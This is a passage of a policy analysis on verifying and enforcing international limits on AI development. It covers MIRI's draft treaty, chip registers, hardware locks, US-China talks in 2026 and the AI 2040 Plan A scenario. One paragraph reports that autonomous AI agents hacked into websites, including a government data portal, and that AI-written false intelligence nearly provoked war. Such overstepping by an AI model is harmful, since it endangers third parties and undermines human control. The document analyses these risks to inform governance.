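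Members would have to register every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by calculating how much training an unregistered group of chips could do. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which a training run would require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, above which it would be illegal.

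Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips and, where necessary, move them. The largest data centres could stay where they are. By the estimates in the draft's appendix, authorities would register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, groups of about 100 by day 100, and groups near the 16-chip limit only in the second year. Many governments would therefore miss the treaty's deadline for the smallest groups even if they tried.

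The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea but consider this one necessary. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years 16 chips would do work that had originally taken 144, and inspectors would have to look for groups of fewer than two chips to maintain the same protection.

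Scher and colleagues concede other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They acknowledge that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers, but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power more.

### From a complaint to the use of force

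If one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for a similar explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser can also ask for a challenge inspection, and once the AI agreement's Executive Council approves one, the host must grant access within 24 hours. If the accuser waits for the explanation and the Council approves at once, inspectors can enter about six days after the complaint.

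The Council may delay approving an inspection, or never approve it. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could approve an inspection only by consensus, so the draft as written appears to let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The two powers would have other evidence. Inspectors from both would have to be present at any site planning a training run above 10^22 operations and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also use their own intelligence. A government that vetoed an inspection of itself would look guilty, though it might only be protecting a military secret.

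If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any member could take "protective actions" without prior approval from the Council. Except in an emergency, it would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facility. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it end these actions, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

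MIRI notes that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft agreement gives members a procedure for doing this and limits what the attacker may do. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it would probably not reach a consensus if the United States and China were on opposite sides.

| | MAIM | MIRI draft treaty |
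|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each rival government | The Council on inspections, each member on protective actions |
| Evidence | Spying, satellites and any inspections the rival accepts | Chip registers, resident inspectors, whistleblowers and both powers' intelligence |
| Means | Sabotage, cyberattacks, missiles, wider hostilities | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes |
| Time before action | Not fixed | Five days for an explanation and one for access, with no limit on the Council's deliberations |

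Under both proposals, a dispute between the two leading powers can therefore end with one government deciding alone whether to attack the other. The treaty would give that government better evidence and more steps to try first. The Council is more likely to agree to act against a weaker country, which would also find joint sanctions or a joint threat harder to resist.

### Is six days fast enough?

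Whether six days is fast enough depends on how many chips the violator has and how much training a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. The next table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 performs about 990 trillion useful operations a second, roughly two and a half times the speed assumed earlier.

| H100 chips in the secret project | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
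|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is far from breakout at present, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 operations, a project with 10,000 chips would take almost four months to train it, and the six-day procedure would use about 5% of that time. With 100,000 chips, training would take 12 days and the procedure would use half of them, leaving very little time for detection and for whatever followed the inspection.

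Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might break out quickly because the treaty leaves chips in existence. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would make the timing condition far easier to meet, but people could no longer use existing AI systems. As a compromise, the Council could limit the number of new chips made each year.

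### The charge that states would cheat in secret

Scher and colleagues argue that a government that signed the treaty but ran a hidden project would have to escape many kinds of monitoring at once. Even a classified programme probably bought its chips through suppliers whose records investigators could check. Its electricity use, technicians or researchers might also expose it, and treaty members would have to offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and watch for unexplained job changes.

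This is a good answer for a large project that has yet to acquire its chips, but it is less convincing for chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. These are presumably spread among many buyers, but a government that secretly collected 100,000 of them could perform 10^27 operations in about four months. It would also have to power them unnoticed, which would be difficult at a single site.

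Small research projects would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. For such cases they rely on whistleblowers and the fear of punishment, which are meant to make success unlikely but can't guarantee detection.

### Withdrawal and hardware locks

A government could also leave the agreement openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposed. During that year the country would have to destroy its registered chips and advanced chip-making equipment, or move them abroad under control approved by the Council. Even after leaving, it would remain subject to protective actions.

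A country that withdraws to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the NPT and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If a country with 100,000 registered chips expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once, but the notice period would not slow its training, and other governments would still have to decide whether to attack.

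Hardware locks could make that decision less drastic. Scher and colleagues suggest two kinds, as options outside the treaty's main text. The United States and China could each install a switch that could permanently shut down the chips in the other's data centres. Or manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission.

If chips needed renewable permission to run, other countries could stop a violator by refusing to renew it, and the response would not depend on anyone's willingness to bomb a building. If each permission lasted 30 days, 100,000 chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations after the other countries stopped renewing it. A one-day permission would cut this to less than 10^25. But shorter permissions would make a technical fault or a political quarrel more likely to interrupt legitimate services. A switch that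 permanently disabled the chips would be riskier, because a hacker or a hostile government could use it to destroy a country's computing industry.

No existing lock would withstand a capable government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and think engineers could add them to existing chips in another one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Every country would also have to trust that the lock did nothing else, which is hard to check in a finished chip. A lock would have no effect on old chips that a government had hidden before inspectors could fit one.

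### When the chip register becomes a target list

Concentrating chips in fewer places makes them easier to inspect and, as Scher and colleagues intend, easier to disable. But it also makes an honest country more vulnerable. Under the draft, each country would update a register of its chips' locations and quantities at least every 90 days. If a country kept a million chips at ten sites, a rival could disable all of them by hitting those sites.

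That country would have a reason to keep a secret reserve even if it had no plans to build superintelligence. If it hid 5% of the million chips, the reserve could perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Its rival could not tell whether the reserve was for insurance or a breakout, and might hide some chips too. After an attack on the registered sites, only the hidden chips would be left, and inspectors would have no record of them. Iran's uranium similarly became harder to account for after the 2025 strikes.

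Coe and Vaynman's bounds on access help show when the threat of force does more harm than good. In the earlier invented example, a 33% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, and the inspected state could accept a chance of up to 80%. Suppose a violator who is caught also suffers a strike that hurts it as much as losing its reward for compliance. A chance of about 17% is then enough to deter cheating. But information about sites is worth more to a rival that has prepared to strike. If full access becomes four times as valuable to an attacker, the inspected state can accept at most a 20% chance of detection, which is slightly more than the 17% needed, so a deal is still possible. If it becomes eight times as valuable, the limit falls to 10% and no deal is possible.

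Governments could reduce the harm to civilians from an attack by placing data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Scher and colleagues leave this out of the treaty because many data centres are already near cities, and because they expect other countries could shut those data centres down without much damage to the surroundings. Remote sites might also make an attack politically easier.

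The order of steps affects each country's exposure too. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
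3. They negotiate limits and test ways to monitor how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world applies the solutions and develops superintelligence safely.

Each country would thus reveal the locations of important data centres in the second stage, before the other had accepted any limit. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to take a similar risk with its uranium. This exchange would be more balanced, because both countries would report together and satellites already show the largest sites. Military and intelligence data centres pose a harder problem, and the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That would protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but a government planning to cheat would have good reason to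 do so there.

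## 2026: What the United States and China accept, and which first steps are proposed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. They agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They did not agree to limit their AI development or to verify anything.

### What the two governments agreed

In November 2023, the United States and China recognised a need for formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). In 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They discussed AI again during trade negotiations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.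 American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit to Washington ended, both governments announced that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share.

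War on the Rocks (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

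On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds that the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

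Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The military principle would be very hard to verify, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer approved a machine's decision. Neither government has published a definition of a "major" action, which adds to the difficulty. The leaders' next chance to settle such details was the December G20 summit in Miami.

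China has been more willing than the United States to support international rules. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set them, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. But China's support for rules doesn't mean it would accept a freeze. War on the Rocks notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A freeze at present levels would conflict with that goal if China is behind.

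### Why both the leader and the follower might refuse

Warning is most useful to the country more likely to be surprised. If the United States is well ahead, it is more likely to break out than China, so a regime that gives both countries equal warning mainly protects China. Monitoring could also let China learn from more advanced American work. In return, the United States would get warning of a secret Chinese project, and China would have less reason to sabotage American data centres out of fear. These benefits matter more to the United States if it is unsure of its lead.

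A pause would spare the follower a race it might lose, but it might also keep the follower in second place indefinitely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to either country, and that losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. A lasting pause is worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower. Let c be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the follower's chance of winning if it does not. The follower prefers the pause if

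(1 − c) × w × 100 < 40,

and the leader prefers it if

(1 − c) × (1 − w) × 100 < 60.

| Chance that the race ends in catastrophe | Leader prefers a pause if w is | Follower prefers a pause if w is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 40% | Below 40% |
| 10% | Above 33% | Below 44% |
| 30% | Above 14% | Below 57% |
| 50% | Any value | Below 80% |

Without a shared danger, the two countries can never both prefer a pause. At a 30% risk they have plenty of room for a deal, provided they have similar estimates of each side's chance of winning the race. If the leader gives the follower a 10% chance while the follower gives itself 60%, both refuse. Better information about the lead could therefore help, but one side could also learn from it that it has little to gain from a pause.

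The countries may disagree about both the size of the American lead and how long it will last. Anthropic, an American AI developer, argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation of American models. An American official who accepts this might want to close the loopholes and extend the lead before negotiating. A Chinese official could conclude from the same evidence that American export controls have gaps and that the lead will shrink.

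Under the simplified formula used earlier for Gan's model, a follower that keeps learning from the paused leader closes a six-month lead in about 12 months and an 18-month lead in about 18, assuming that the longer lead means a gap three times as large. If the follower learns nothing more from the leader, those times rise to about 20 and 34 months. So a six-month lead with no leaks can give slightly more protection than an 18-month lead with leaks.

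In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. A confident leader gives up little by talking, but the same confidence makes a pause less attractive. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

### Confidence-building measures first

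War on the Rocks describes the incident channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps intended to make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on measures to prevent incidents at sea. In 1987 they added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

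An AI channel could help in a similar way. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. War on the Rocks also describes how, in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, false intelligence written by an AI system almost brought the two countries to war.

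A call through the channel would not prove that an intrusion was an accident, since an attacker could make the same claim. A government would be more convincing if it provided records of what the agents did and showed that it had stopped them, but this would expose details of its systems. Admitting that a developer had lost control would also be embarrassing. The government might therefore delay the call until it knew more, which could leave the other side without an explanation when it most needed one.

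Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A separate military working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2–3 November 2026. Either government can easily end such arrangements, so they are safe to accept but unreliable in a serious dispute.

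If the two countries exchanged testing methods, as Bessent proposed, each would learn which dangers the other can measure. The exchange could make models safer in both countries even without a treaty. But a good test can also help a developer improve the ability being tested, so governments would have to be careful about sharing tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The case for starting verification research early is stronger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists it among measures that should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Harack and colleagues argue that such research could reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement. The United States and China could test network taps and sealed computers on purpose-built equipment, without opening a working laboratory to inspection.

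### Declared training runs and chip inventories

After these measures, the countries could notify each other of large training runs. The notices would reveal roughly when each country's leading developers were working on new models and how much compute they had. The United States would probably reveal more if it had more large projects. Either country could stop sending notices, but it could not take back what it had already revealed.

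Even if no treaty followed, the notices would give each side a baseline for judging later claims. Without verification they would be a poor warning of danger, because a country could leave out its most sensitive runs. But if satellites or informers exposed such a run, its omission would be evidence that the country had tried to hide it.

A chip inventory would give each country a list of possible targets in the other. China would also have to declare chips smuggled in despite American export controls. If the United States used the inventory to close the smuggling routes, China would lose supplies by reporting honestly, so it would have a reason to leave those chips out. An amnesty for chips already in China could remove that incentive, but the United States would have to accept chips it had tried to keep out.

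In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the United States and China could cooperate on smaller steps, including reciprocal notifications, common tests for catastrophic capabilities, and managed access to declared civilian data centres. Leaving out military sites would make inspections easier to accept, but access to civilian sites alone would not be enough to verify a strict limit.

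### The sequence in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled *Plan A*, describes a much more ambitious route. It is a fictional history of a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and its authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of them, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the sequence:

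1. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their major purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other.
2. All new training stops that year, while existing models keep running. The countries fit each other's data centres with devices that check for new training.
3. In 2030 training resumes under joint rules, and developers publish nearly all their AI research.
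4. In 2035, when AI equals the best human experts in every field, the countries stop increasing its capabilities and concentrate on making it trustworthy.
5. In 2040 they carefully resume progress towards superintelligence.

A complete pause comes before the more complicated rules because it is easier to verify. Inspectors only have to determine whether a data centre is training a model, not whether that training is allowed. The 1987 ban on a whole class of missiles simplified inspection in a similar way.

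The inventory starts with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year it covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents in the scenario. The inspectors cannot trace about 1% of sales to a final location, but later find half of the missing compute with the help of satellite images. To find the rest, governments offer amnesty and cash to anyone who comes forward.

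On those figures, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents, and the missing 0.5% is about 1.4 million. If each ran at 400 trillion operations a second, together they could perform 10^27 operations in about three weeks. They would probably be scattered among many owners, but a secret project that gathered even a fraction of them would be large by today's standards.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, uses a higher figure of about 1.5% for the compute that might escape tracking. Hamamoto reports the team's estimate that a violator would need more than ten years to turn this into a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. By a rough calculation, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need algorithms about 67 times as efficient to match what the whole stock could do at the start. If efficiency triples every year, that takes under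 four years. For it to take ten years, efficiency would have to grow no faster than about 1.5-fold a year, which is below most of the estimates discussed earlier.

Under the proposal, progress would come mainly from more compute, partly because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once it is known. Yet developers would also publish nearly all their research. Publication would let outside experts look for dangers and make it harder for a company to hide what it had trained a model to do. But it would also help any secret project and permanently end much of the American advantage in algorithms.

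Plan A places new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia to discourage either side from leaving the deal. If the deal collapsed, each country could try to seize the chips within its reach, but their owner would destroy them first. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The consultants of 1946 also relied on where plants were located, but they expected each nation to seize the plants on its own soil and use them. Under Plan A, both countries would lose the new data centres but keep the published algorithms. Whichever country could replace its chips sooner might then take the lead.

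Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres might encourage a country to attack first, or to destroy its own chips during a false alarm. He also criticises the plan for treating the host countries as convenient locations rather than governments with their own interests. He has a good case, because the threat works only if Canada and Mongolia accept the danger of hosting the chips.

The scenario also gives the United States 35% of compute and robots, China 20%, and the rest of the world 45%. This split could make China permanently inferior, as a follower fears, although public research would narrow its disadvantage in algorithms. China might still accept the split if it expected to lose an open race. In the scenario, Chinese leaders worry about what the United States would do if it reached superintelligence first.

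The table compares these steps.

| Step | What it reveals | Most exposed | Can a country reverse it? | Useful if nothing follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Failures and possible attacks | The caller | Yes, by not answering | Yes, in a crisis |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which dangers each side can measure | The country with better tests | Not for methods already shared | Yes, if developers use them |
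| Research on verification | Little about current models | Neither, on separate test equipment | Yes | Yes, it saves time later |
| Notice of training runs | Size and timing of large projects | Probably the leader | Only for future notices | Somewhat, as a baseline |
| Chip inventory | Locations, quantities and smuggling routes | China over smuggled chips, both as targets | Only for future updates | Somewhat, for tracking chips |
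| Pause in training | How each country uses its data centres | The leader if its lead leaks, the follower if the pause has no end | Yes, but not the lost time | Somewhat, it gives time for safety research |
| Publication of research | Nearly all new algorithms | The leader | No | Yes for outside scrutiny, but it also helps violators |
| Data centres within a rival's reach | Exact locations | Both, and the host countries | Only slowly | No |

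### Too slow or too ambitious

AI may advance faster than governments can work through the early steps. In the Cold War, 24 years passed between the hotline of 1963 and the risk-reduction centres of 1987. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote Plan A, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. In Plan A, the United States does not propose the deal until 2029. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that states could need five years of serious work before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. If both estimates are right, it is dangerous both to prepare slowly and to sign a deal that nobody can yet check.

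War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. A regular dialogue might let both governments appear to manage the danger while they build larger data centres. This is a reason to judge the dialogue by practical results, such as a definition of an incident or a joint test of verification equipment.

A comprehensive treaty could in principle meet more of the criteria, but no government has offered one. Trump's statements in September and November are hard to reconcile with a pause or foreign inspectors. Hamamoto reports that five of the people who wrote Plan A give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and a race at nearly full speed a 25% to 50% chance. They still recommend trying, because one of them, Eli Lifland, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A, compared with 25% in such a race. These are personal judgements,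 and Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures.

The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the United States might begin with its own AI developers. Its August 2026 post, *How to pace the US frontier*, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to Hamamoto's summary, the group's options include a temporary pause, a rule that developers use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, and a rule that companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

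Domestic limits would not need China's consent, and the government could lift them quickly. The group argues that the limits would also slow China, whose developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. But the United States would carry most of the risk if China used the time to catch up, and American companies would face restrictions that their Chinese rivals did not. Such limits would also be the "brakes" that Trump has rejected.

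Within months, a crisis could change what the governments accept, as the Cuban missile crisis did when it led to the hotline. Engineers probably could not build and test verification equipment that quickly. If a serious AI incident made both governments willing to negotiate, they could sign only what they could already check, unless the technical work had started years before.
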